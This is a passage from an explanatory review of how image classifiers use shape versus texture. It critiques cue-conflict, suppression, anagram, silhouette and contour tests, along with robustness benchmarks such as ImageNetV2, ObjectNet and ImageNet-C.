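People may also have named the shape because they couldn't make out the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict images. They got the shape right in 78% of cases and the texture in only 42%. They also agreed little with one another about the texture, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This could also explain why the group told to ignore shapes kept naming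 them. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and networks, but the 95.9% figure reflects both what people prefer and what they can recognise.

### Problems with the ratio

Shape bias is a ratio, so networks with different abilities can have the same score. Kim and colleagues compare a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes. A network could also raise its score just by getting worse at recognising textures. One that guessed at random among the 16 categories would match each cue equally often and score 50%, higher than any of the four original networks.

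These possibilities are realistic because networks often match neither cue. Kim and colleagues found that, with the choice limited to the 16 categories, convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of conflict images on average and the texture in 30%, so about half of the answers matched neither and were excluded. When any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories counted as an answer, the networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" and whose second is "cat" counts as answering "cat" in the 16-category version, because "rabbit" is not on the list.

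The vision-language models matched one of the cues in 79% of images when they chose from the list, so their scores are based on many more answers. With an average shape bias of 61.6%, they must have named the shape in roughly half of all images. The gap between these models and ImageNet networks is therefore not an artefact of the shape-bias ratio. Imagen's shape bias of 99% means that it hardly ever named the texture, but it doesn't show how often Imagen recognised the shape.

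### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and compared the accuracy with that on the unaltered photographs. They describe the original conflict experiment as measuring a preference, while they wanted to measure *reliance*, the accuracy that a classifier loses when a cue is gone. A network may name the texture in a conflict image because the texture is more conspicuous there, even if it doesn't need texture to classify a normal photograph.

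They used 16 categories with 50 photographs each, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a six-by-six grid, which gives pieces about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths fur but keeps the boundary between a cat and a pale wall fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task with the same 200-millisecond exposure, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Participants chose from a list of names and could also click "not clear".

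The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
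| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps four-fifths of its accuracy when much of the texture is removed, but little more than a quarter when the picture is cut into 36 pieces. People also lose the most accuracy on the cut-up pictures, but far less than the ResNet-50 does. Modern training, which alters the training images in more varied ways and lasts longer, more than doubles the share of accuracy the same design keeps on those pictures. CLIP is very close to people in every column. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

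The strength of that conclusion depends on whether each alteration removes one cue and leaves the others. The researchers checked this on 800 photographs. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail, and shape by comparing the edges before and after. With the unaltered photograph scored as 1, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling 36 pieces left all of the texture and 0.18 of the shape. The comparison between 80% and 28% therefore sets removing about half the texture against removing most of the shape. A fair comparison would remove equal amounts of each, and it isn't obvious how to equate them. The researchers found broadly the same pattern of reliance with Gaussian blur, which left less texture (0.35) but also less shape (0.66) than the bilateral filter.

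The shape measure can't separate damage to local shape from damage to the overall arrangement, because it compares edges at the same place in both pictures. An ear that moves intact from the top left to the bottom right counts as lost. The name "local shape" for the six-by-six test is therefore based on the size of the pieces rather than on this measure. That seems reasonable, since many ears and wheels won't fit into 37-pixel pieces, but the same shuffle also destroys every larger arrangement.

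Shuffling also creates straight seams that natural photographs don't have. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of an eight-by-eight shuffle onto the intact photograph. The standard ResNet-50 fell to 54% from the seams alone and to 7% from the full shuffle. For ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, the figures were 91% and 35%. The full shuffle does more damage than the seams alone, but a good part of ResNet-50's loss comes from the seams, which are unrelated to the object's shape.

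Seams also limit what the test shows about global shape. BagNet-33 is designed to ignore the arrangement of its patches, yet it would probably do badly on a picture cut into 36 pieces, because a 33-pixel-wide window rarely fits inside a 37-pixel-wide piece without crossing a seam. Any network that depends on structures a few dozen pixels across would be expected to lose much of its accuracy in this test, whether or not it also uses their arrangement.

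The scoring rule exaggerates the fall a little, because it counts an answer as correct only if the network gives the right category a probability above 0.5. Answers that are right but unsure are therefore marked wrong. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the figure for the standard ResNet-50 on images in 36 pieces rose from 28% to 36%, and the figure for smoothed texture rose from 80% to 84%. The order of the cues stayed the same.

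### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues also tested shape against texture, but put the two cues in separate images. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs of each. To make a shape image, a program isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cut small squares from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranged them to fill the picture. People then removed the images that had come out badly.

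The score makes use of a network's whole ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet categories:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct category in the ranking for image *i*. If the correct category comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. The researchers compute it separately for shape images and texture images, so a network can score high on both or low on both. They also divide the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a new measure of preference.

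In one study, 66 people recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images. They agreed with one another far more than on the conflict images (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture). Convolutional networks put the right category first for an average of 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. Both sets were much easier than the conflict images for people and networks.

The next table compares the older shape bias with the new sensitivities, all measured by Kim and colleagues. "Adversarially trained" means that the network was trained on adversarial examples.

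| Network | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

As expected, BagNet-33 is good with texture and poor with contours that extend beyond a patch. The standard ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both cues, although its shape bias of 22% suggests that texture dominates. AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16 but recognises the contour drawings less well, so its higher score seems to reflect weakness at texture more than strength at shape. Shape bias, the older measure, is also not very stable. This rerun reproduces the original 22% for ResNet-50, but AlexNet drops from 43% to 26% and VGG-16 from 17% to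 11%.

The last row shows how misleading the ratio can be. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 22% to 74%, even though the network became less sensitive to both shape and texture. Shape bias on the conflict images also rose when the researchers stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer digits, a common way to save memory, although ImageNet accuracy and both sensitivities fell.

Among ResNet-50s that differed only in training, greater sensitivity to either shape or texture was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy. Across convolutional networks of different designs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the region that a feature can cover (correlation 0.94), and texture sensitivity was higher in networks where that region was small. The researchers note that these correlations don't establish a cause.

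REFINED-BIAS takes its shape and texture scores from different categories, so its new preference measure compares, for example, how well a network recognises hourglasses with how well it recognises strawberries. It does not show which cue a network would follow if one object offered both. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues added categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, training methods that should encourage the use of shape no longer produced a significant shift. The contour drawings include the hands of a clock as well as its rim, so a high shape score can come from local shape, global shape or both.

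The researchers also validated the test partly by whether its results matched their assumption that certain kinds of training strengthen shape and adversarial training doesn't. They fault the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues for not registering the expected shift towards shape. But training on stylised images might change what a network prefers without changing how much its performance drops when images are filtered, in which case the suppression test would correctly show no shift. The agreement between people is better evidence for REFINED-BIAS because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how training works.

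### Preference and reliance

A classifier can prefer one cue to another without relying on either, because cues in ordinary photographs overlap. If a classifier can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline, removing one cue doesn't reduce its accuracy, since the other is still there. By the suppression test it relies on neither. A small drop in accuracy under suppression therefore shows that the classifier can do without a cue, but it may still use the cue when it is present. When an image combines the outline of a horse with the stripes of a zebra, the classifier has to favour one cue, which reveals a preference, though such conflicts are rare in photographs.

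The findings on the standard ResNet-50 are compatible if we distinguish the cue it follows in a conflict from the cues it needs. It usually follows texture when the texture covers the whole picture and contradicts the shape. But it can do without much of the texture in a normal photograph, and it does badly when the photograph is in small pieces. Part of the original claim still holds, since standard ImageNet networks answer conflict images very differently from people, and no one has shown that the icons or the unreadable textures account for the whole gap. When Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment with texture-filled silhouettes on a white background, people still leaned towards shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which fits what Tartaglini and colleagues found later.

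The conflict experiment doesn't show that these networks are blind to shape, and ResNet-50's balanced scores on REFINED-BIAS are evidence that it is not. A texture bias isn't built into convolutional networks either. The original researchers attributed the bias to the training images and showed that different images could reverse it. But their conclusion that networks classify by "local textures instead of global object shapes" combined two distinctions, texture versus shape and local versus global, and so left out local shape. The suppression results make local shape the most likely main cue for the standard ResNet-50. Tests with silhouettes and rearranged parts can address whether such networks also use global shape.

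How much a classifier relies on a feature also depends on the task. After texture smoothing, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories, probably because texture matters more for telling similar animals apart. With local shape disrupted, it kept 24% of its accuracy on the 1,000 categories, and accuracy fell more than it did after smoothing for 88% of them. Local shape mattered unusually little for some categories, including zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls. Texture mattered unusually much for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a wavy coat.

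Burgert and colleagues then trained the same network design from scratch on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and photographs of skin. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy from texture smoothing and less from shuffling. Fields and housing estates have few distinctive outlines, so texture may be the right cue for classifying them.

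## Tests of whether networks recognise an object's overall shape

A network can have a high shape bias without using global shape, because a cue-conflict image of a cat keeps the cat's local contours as well as its overall form. If the network answers "cat" because of the pointed ears alone, that still counts as a shape answer.

Tests with shuffled photographs don't establish whether a network uses overall shape either. When Burgert and colleagues rearranged the nine pieces of a photograph, even people, who can use arrangement, lost very little accuracy. Each piece was about 75 pixels wide, enough for a whole head, and still showed fur and colour, so an observer could often identify the object without knowing where the piece belonged. To test for global shape, researchers have to remove those other cues or make them useless, then check whether the answer depends on how the parts fit together.

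### Silhouettes with their parts in the wrong place

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran five experiments of this kind on AlexNet and VGG-19. In the first, they filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19. Its first answer matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. On average, it ranked the shape's category 209th out of 1,000, although people in pilot studies named the shapes easily. The shape was among the network's first five answers for 7 of the 20 manufactured objects and 1 of the 20 animals.

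VGG-19 gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category in 23 of the 40 images, and a lower one in the other 17. The closely related VGG-16 favoured texture far more strongly in cue-conflict images, but the texture also filled the background in those images, whereas in these it stops at the object's outline. VGG-19's first answer matched neither the object's shape nor its texture in 31 of the 40 images. The unfamiliar style alone could explain many of those failures, since nothing in the training set looks like a teapot with the surface of a golf ball.

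Baker, Lu and colleagues call a related difficulty the latency problem. A network may have captured an object's shape even though other cues decide its answer. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise notes that a network's intermediate layers may still encode shape when texture determines the output. Failure on one kind of odd picture is therefore weak evidence that a network has not captured shape. The networks also failed on glass figurines and outline drawings, but they recognised some plain silhouettes, which gave the researchers a basis for further tests.

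In the last experiment, the researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes while preserving much of the local contour. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they had for the intact shapes. The researchers then kept the overall form but altered the fine detail of the contour, for example by making it jagged. People still recognised these silhouettes easily, but the networks no longer classified them correctly.

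Unfamiliar style can't explain the first result, because scrambled and intact silhouettes are equally unlike photographs and the networks labelled both in the same way. It could explain part of the second, because a jagged edge is a new local pattern that might cause errors whatever else the network had learned about the object. The conclusion that such networks "have no access to global object shapes" is also broad for a study of two designs from 2012 and 2014.

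The same group later dealt with the problem of style by training networks on the kind of picture used in the test. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification by deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell circles from squares, then tested them on squares whose sides were made of small curves and circles made of small corners. The networks mostly went by the small elements, calling the curvy squares circles. Networks trained on circles and squares with many kinds of element followed the overall shape much more often, but a further experiment found no sign that even these networks were sensitive to how the elements were arranged.

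Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's head might face left while its legs faced right. York University quoted Elder as calling the results "Frankensteins", with "all the right local features, but in the wrong places". The alteration made the animals harder for people to recognise but had no comparable effect on the networks. Changes to design and training that were meant to make networks more like the brain didn't make them sensitive to overall shape.

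The intact silhouettes again serve as the control for style. The comparison works only if a network recognises the intact animals better than chance, because a network that guesses will score equally well on both versions. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues pointed out that the flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

### Two objects from the same pieces

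Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pictures whose pieces can be rearranged to show a different object. For example, the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They produced these pictures with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a description. At each step the generator estimates the noise twice, once for the picture as it stands, with a wolf as the target, and once for the picture with its pieces rearranged, with an elephant as the target. The program puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum to remove a little noise from the picture. After many steps, the pieces fit the wolf description in their original order and the elephant description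 when rearranged. All the descriptions specified a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so surface texture gives little information about the category.

A classifier that only adds up evidence from separate pieces gets the same total for both pictures. It must give the same answer twice, and at most one of those answers can be right. The *configural shape score* therefore gives credit only when a network names both members of a pair:

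$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair *i*, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the objects in them, and *f* is the network's prediction. A network that labels every wolf, and every elephant made from the same pieces, as "wolf" is right half the time but scores 0. With nine categories, random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise just because a network gets worse at classifying by texture.

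Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Some showed almost no sensitivity to arrangement, while the best came close to the human score. Three of the networks show how little ImageNet accuracy reveals about this:

| Network | Kind of training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captioned images | 74.96% | 77.78% |
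| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels or captions | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The first two are transformers of the same size with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. SigLIP learns to match images with captions, much as CLIP does. DINOv2 learns by giving similar descriptions to different crops of the same picture. Networks from these two families scored highest, along with EVA-CLIP, which was also trained on captions. Doshi and colleagues suggest that both kinds of training reward consistency across the whole image. That is plausible, but these models also differ from the lower-scoring ones in the amount and variety of their training images.

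All three scores in the table are multiples of 1/72, which would fit a test with one pair for each of the 72 ordered combinations of two different categories. If so, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. The gap between 24% and 78% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Results on the configural shape score also showed the weakness of shape bias described at the start of this section. Training on stylised images, training on adversarial examples and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raised shape bias substantially, but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

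Unfamiliar style could in principle explain the low scores, because a network that can't interpret black paint on grey will fail both pictures in a pair, however it handles arrangement. SigLIP was probably trained on many more paintings than a network that learned from ImageNet photographs. But networks trained on copies of ImageNet in the style of paintings still gained little, so familiarity with paint is evidently not enough to score well. A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because familiarity with the style wouldn't let a network tell the two pictures apart from their separate pieces.

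A network might score well by using the seams, where different pieces meet in the two arrangements, instead of the object's overall shape. The researchers also trimmed each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes a strip from the outer pieces and so leaves the two pictures with slightly different contents. BagNets are a control for both problems, because their small windows straddle the seams and would detect any local difference left by the trimming, yet they scored near chance. The control can't show how much of the object a successful network uses. Each piece is a quarter of the picture's width, and two or three neighbouring pieces might form an elephant's head. A high score therefore proves that a network combines pieces, but not that it uses the outline of the whole animal.

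### What happens inside the networks

Transformers can be examined more closely because information passes between image patches only through attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one part of the network at a time. Each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of itself in the "attend inside" condition, and only on patches farther away in the "attend outside" condition. The class token, from which the network computes its answer, could still draw on all patches.

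Restricting DINOv2 to connections between nearby patches greatly reduced its configural shape score, especially in the middle layers. Restricting it to connections between distant patches made hardly any difference. Removing distant connections did less damage to the low-scoring ViT-B/16. A comparison of how each layer represents the pictures also showed a shift from local to global coding about halfway through the network, and this shift predicted the configural shape score.

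They concluded that interactions between patches more than two steps apart are both necessary and sufficient for recognising the anagrams. However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of connections. "Attend inside" leaves each patch connected to at most 13 of the 256 patches, itself included, while "attend outside" removes at most 13. Some of the damage from "attend inside" may come from having so few connections left, and removing an equal number at random would be a fairer comparison. Two patches also cover only 28 pixels, less than half the width of one anagram piece, so some of the "long-range" connections join points within the same piece. Both transformers went through the same procedure, so the difference between them is better evidence that DINOv2 uses distant information in a way that the supervised ViT doesn't.

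Models with high configural shape scores also relied more on the object than on its background, and were more robust to noise. This makes it less likely that the score measures only a skill specific to anagrams, though larger training sets could improve all of these results.

### Silhouettes full of crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. In a third version, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

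No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. Networks trained on images and text together were generally more like people than the others were, but not when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

Black silhouettes are rare among photographs, so poor performance on them alone could be due to their unfamiliar style. The other conditions are only weak evidence against this explanation. Patches of fur without an animal and pictures packed with tiny cats are also unusual, and a network that failed on anything unusual would fail on those too. However, a patch of fur still looks like part of a photograph.

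In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines with many small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly, but most of the networks answered "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode" (a small worm).

This test is effectively a cue conflict. All four of those answers are ImageNet categories, and a field of small crosses does look like a window screen. The networks followed the filling when it disagreed with the outline, which doesn't show that they couldn't recognise the outline. Making them choose among the 48 everyday categories would help to distinguish a preference for the filling from an inability to recognise the outline, as would comparing the crosses with a filling that resembles no category.

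### Contours in fragments

People can recognise a banana from a few disconnected strokes because they join fragments that line up into a continuous contour. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested this with 50 people, 1,038 networks and 12 categories of everyday objects. Participants first saw highly fragmented black-and-white versions of the objects. People were accurate even when little of the contour remained, but most networks scored barely above chance (about 8%). Only models trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

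Style is a serious alternative explanation, since scattered strokes look even less like photographs than silhouettes do. The best control compared two kinds of fragment, short line segments that followed the contour and dots. Both are equally unlike photographs, but only the segments show which way the contour continues. People recognised objects more easily from segments than from dots. Networks that showed the same advantage for segments did better on the task, and the advantage grew with the size of the training set. Familiarity with drawings could still explain some of the improvement in the largest models, because billions of web images include many drawings.

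In a similar task, Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues briefly showed sparse or disrupted outlines of objects to children aged three to five. Temple University (2025) reported that the children outperformed the best vision models, except for those that had received more visual experience than a human could have. Some networks can therefore recognise sparse shapes, but they need far more examples than a child does.

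### Shading and three-dimensional form

The outline is only part of an object's shape. A mug seen from directly above has a nearly round outline, and the inner rim and shading reveal that it is hollow. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) studied such cues in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, using computer models of objects from a collection called ShapeNet. They made 120,000 images of objects from many viewpoints, replacing each object's own texture with another.

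People relied on shape considerably more than the networks did. A vision transformer was the most accurate network and the most like people. But people and networks did different tasks in this study, so the exact size of the gap between them is not very informative.

Baker, Cutler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. People may have a capacity for perceiving shape that networks lack, or networks may represent shape well enough but give it less weight than texture. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained the transformer further on images in which only shape could predict the answer. Earlier studies had found that networks can learn to classify by shape under such conditions, which favours the second explanation. The extra training also familiarises the network with the unusual images before the test, so unfamiliar style is much less likely to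 explain a poor result. However, the transformer might still not learn to use overall shape, because it could succeed by detecting the shape of a part, such as a chair's leg or a mug's handle.

Other research replaces an object's surface with a point cloud, a set of points sampled from that surface in three dimensions. Some networks are trained to classify objects from the coordinates of these points alone, so point clouds are familiar to them, though they may not be to people. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu varied the number of points, the object's orientation and the local geometry. People did well throughout. A transformer matched their pattern of results better than a convolutional network did, which the researchers attribute to the way the transformer combines points into larger and larger groups. None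 of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the study is evidence of what such designs can learn but not of what they learn from ImageNet.

### Why the same models pass some tests and fail others

The best recent models come close to people on the anagrams, but image-text models lost their advantage on the silhouettes of Kato, He and colleagues. The tests require different abilities. In an anagram, the painted pieces join up into eyes, trunks and legs in both arrangements, so a network can succeed by combining neighbouring pieces. A black silhouette has no interior detail, and the useful information is spread along a contour that may run around most of the picture. Crosses are harder still because they add strong evidence for something else. Fragments require the network to bridge gaps.

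The tests also differ in which answers they allow. The anagram test allows only nine categories, so a network can't answer "window screen" even if it ranks that label first. In the cue-conflict tests of Kim and colleagues, shortening the list of answers raised the share of shape answers. This difference alone could make a model do much better on anagrams than on cross-filled silhouettes. None of the studies ran all of these tests on one set of models with one scoring rule, so their results don't show how much each difference contributes.

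Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining failures come from a network's design or its training. Kayyam (2026) argues in a position paper, *CNNs Don't See Shape*, that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes through the layers once and in one direction, gives them a texture bias. In Kayyam's view, more data or more varied training images won't remove this bias, and only new designs that combine information across the whole image will.

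It is hard to blame texture bias on convolutional architecture, since training on stylised images can reverse the bias in a ResNet-50. It is more plausible that the architecture limits sensitivity to global shape, because stylised training left the configural shape score almost unchanged and the top scorers on the anagrams were all transformers. But using a transformer isn't enough, since the supervised ViT-B/16 scored 54 points below SigLIP's network of the same type and size. Convolutional networks can also learn to group aligned fragments into contours when trained to do so, although ordinary training on object recognition doesn't teach them this.

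Baker and Elder suspected that naming objects was too narrow a task, and suggested training networks on a wider range of tasks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) offers a more specific version of this idea. People can draw shapes as well as recognise them, but the networks in that study had only processed finished images. The paper suggests that this may explain some of the remaining differences between the networks and people, but it did not test this by training a network to draw.

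## Accuracy on newly collected, corrupted and unusual images

Researchers made silhouettes, anagrams and cue-conflict images to study how classifiers use shape. Other tests keep ImageNet's task and categories and change only the images, in one case so slightly that a person would hardly notice. These tests measure how well a classifier's ImageNet accuracy holds up on other images, but they can't alone identify which cue caused a classifier's errors.

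### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new validation set by repeating the steps behind the old one. They took candidate photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Paid workers again voted on the candidates, and an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers mixed original validation images in with the candidates so that they could choose new images with a similar range of selection frequencies. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten per category.

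Every classifier scored roughly 11–14 percentage points lower on the newly collected images than on the original ones. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it shifts a score by at most about one point either way.

The obvious suspicion is that researchers had worn out the old validation set by reusing it, and had ended up with classifiers that suit its images in particular. That would be a simple case of Goodhart's law, and it makes a prediction: the latest classifiers, which come after the most rounds of selection, should lose the most on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Their results fit the line

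$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. A classifier that was 10 points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed either. AlexNet came 64th on both sets, ResNet-152 came 21st on both, and the leaders swapped a few places. Years of reusing the test set had therefore not made the progress illusory.

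Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the validation set did so little harm. Researchers may in effect have used it only to check whether a method beat the best so far, which reveals little about individual images. Or the networks people train may be too similar to one another for selection to favor one that works well only on the old images. The experiment can't rule out that reuse lowered every classifier's accuracy on new images by the same amount, since that would not change their ranking.

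A more important limit for the question of cues is that ImageNetV2 has the same source, categories and kind of voting as ImageNet, so the old shortcuts should still work. If the old photographs show anglers holding up the tench, the new ones will too, and a classifier that gained accuracy by detecting fingers will keep most of that gain. The result is evidence against researchers having tuned their classifiers to particular images, but they may still have tuned them to cues peculiar to this kind of photograph.

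Recht and colleagues think that the new images are simply a little harder. They made two more test sets from the same candidates, all with correct labels, and changed only how popular an image had to be with the workers:

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
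| Most popular images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of version changes accuracy by about 14 points, which is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on a detail of data collection that few users of the benchmark think about. The size of the original drop is also uncertain, because each selection frequency was estimated from as few as ten votes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis which found that the matching was statistically biased and that correcting it would reduce the drop to 3.6%. The finding about ranking doesn't depend on the size of the drop, because scores on all three versions fell close to a straight line.

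### Stranger pictures

Five other test sets differ more from the original photographs. The early results in this table come from papers published between 2019 and 2021 and cover classifiers from that time.

| Test set | Images | What is different | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 18,574 in the 113 categories shared with ImageNet | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Drop of 40–45% |
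| ImageNet-C | ImageNet's validation images, each in 75 damaged versions | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | ResNet-50 makes 77% as many errors as AlexNet |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 in 200 categories | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | ResNet-50: 2.2%, against about 90% on ordinary photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 in 200 categories | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | ResNet-50: 36.1%, against 92.1% |
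| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 in all 1,000 categories | Black-and-white sketches | AlexNet: 12.0%, against 56.5% |

The ObjectNet dataset comes closest to a controlled experiment. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues point out in *ObjectNet* that scientists normally design experiments so that subjects can't succeed by exploiting trivial correlations, and that large vision datasets had no such controls. If backgrounds are random, for example, a classifier can't use a kitchen in the background to identify a teapot.

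Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the original tests gave classifiers whole cluttered scenes, although classifiers learn from pictures with one main object. Some of the drop in accuracy might come from ambiguity about which object to name. For *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he drew boxes around the objects and tested classifiers on the contents. A substantial drop remained in this reanalysis, so clutter was only part of the problem. Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints all change at once in ObjectNet, so the overall figure doesn't measure how much each contributes.

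ImageNet-C uses the old validation images and damages them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 kinds of damage, including motion blur, snow, fog and the blockiness of heavily compressed files, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are much harder than others, so they divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. For damage of type *c*, with $E_{s,c}$ as the share of wrong top-1 answers at severity *s*, the corruption error is

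$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose AlexNet gets 65, 75, 82, 88 and 90% of images wrong as the noise grows, and a newer network gets 40, 52, 64, 76 and 88% wrong. The sums are 400 and 320, so the newer network's corruption error is 320/400, or 80%. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruption types, and it was 76.7% for ResNet-50.

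That apparent progress comes from the newer network's better accuracy on undamaged images. In the example, if AlexNet gets 44% of those images wrong and the newer network 24%, noise adds 400 − 5×44 = 180 points of error to AlexNet and 320 − 5×24 = 200 to the newer network. The newer network still makes fewer mistakes overall, but noise increases its error more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but 77% as many on damaged ones, and there was no real improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets after subtracting clean errors. They discourage training on the kinds of damage used in the test, because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar damage.

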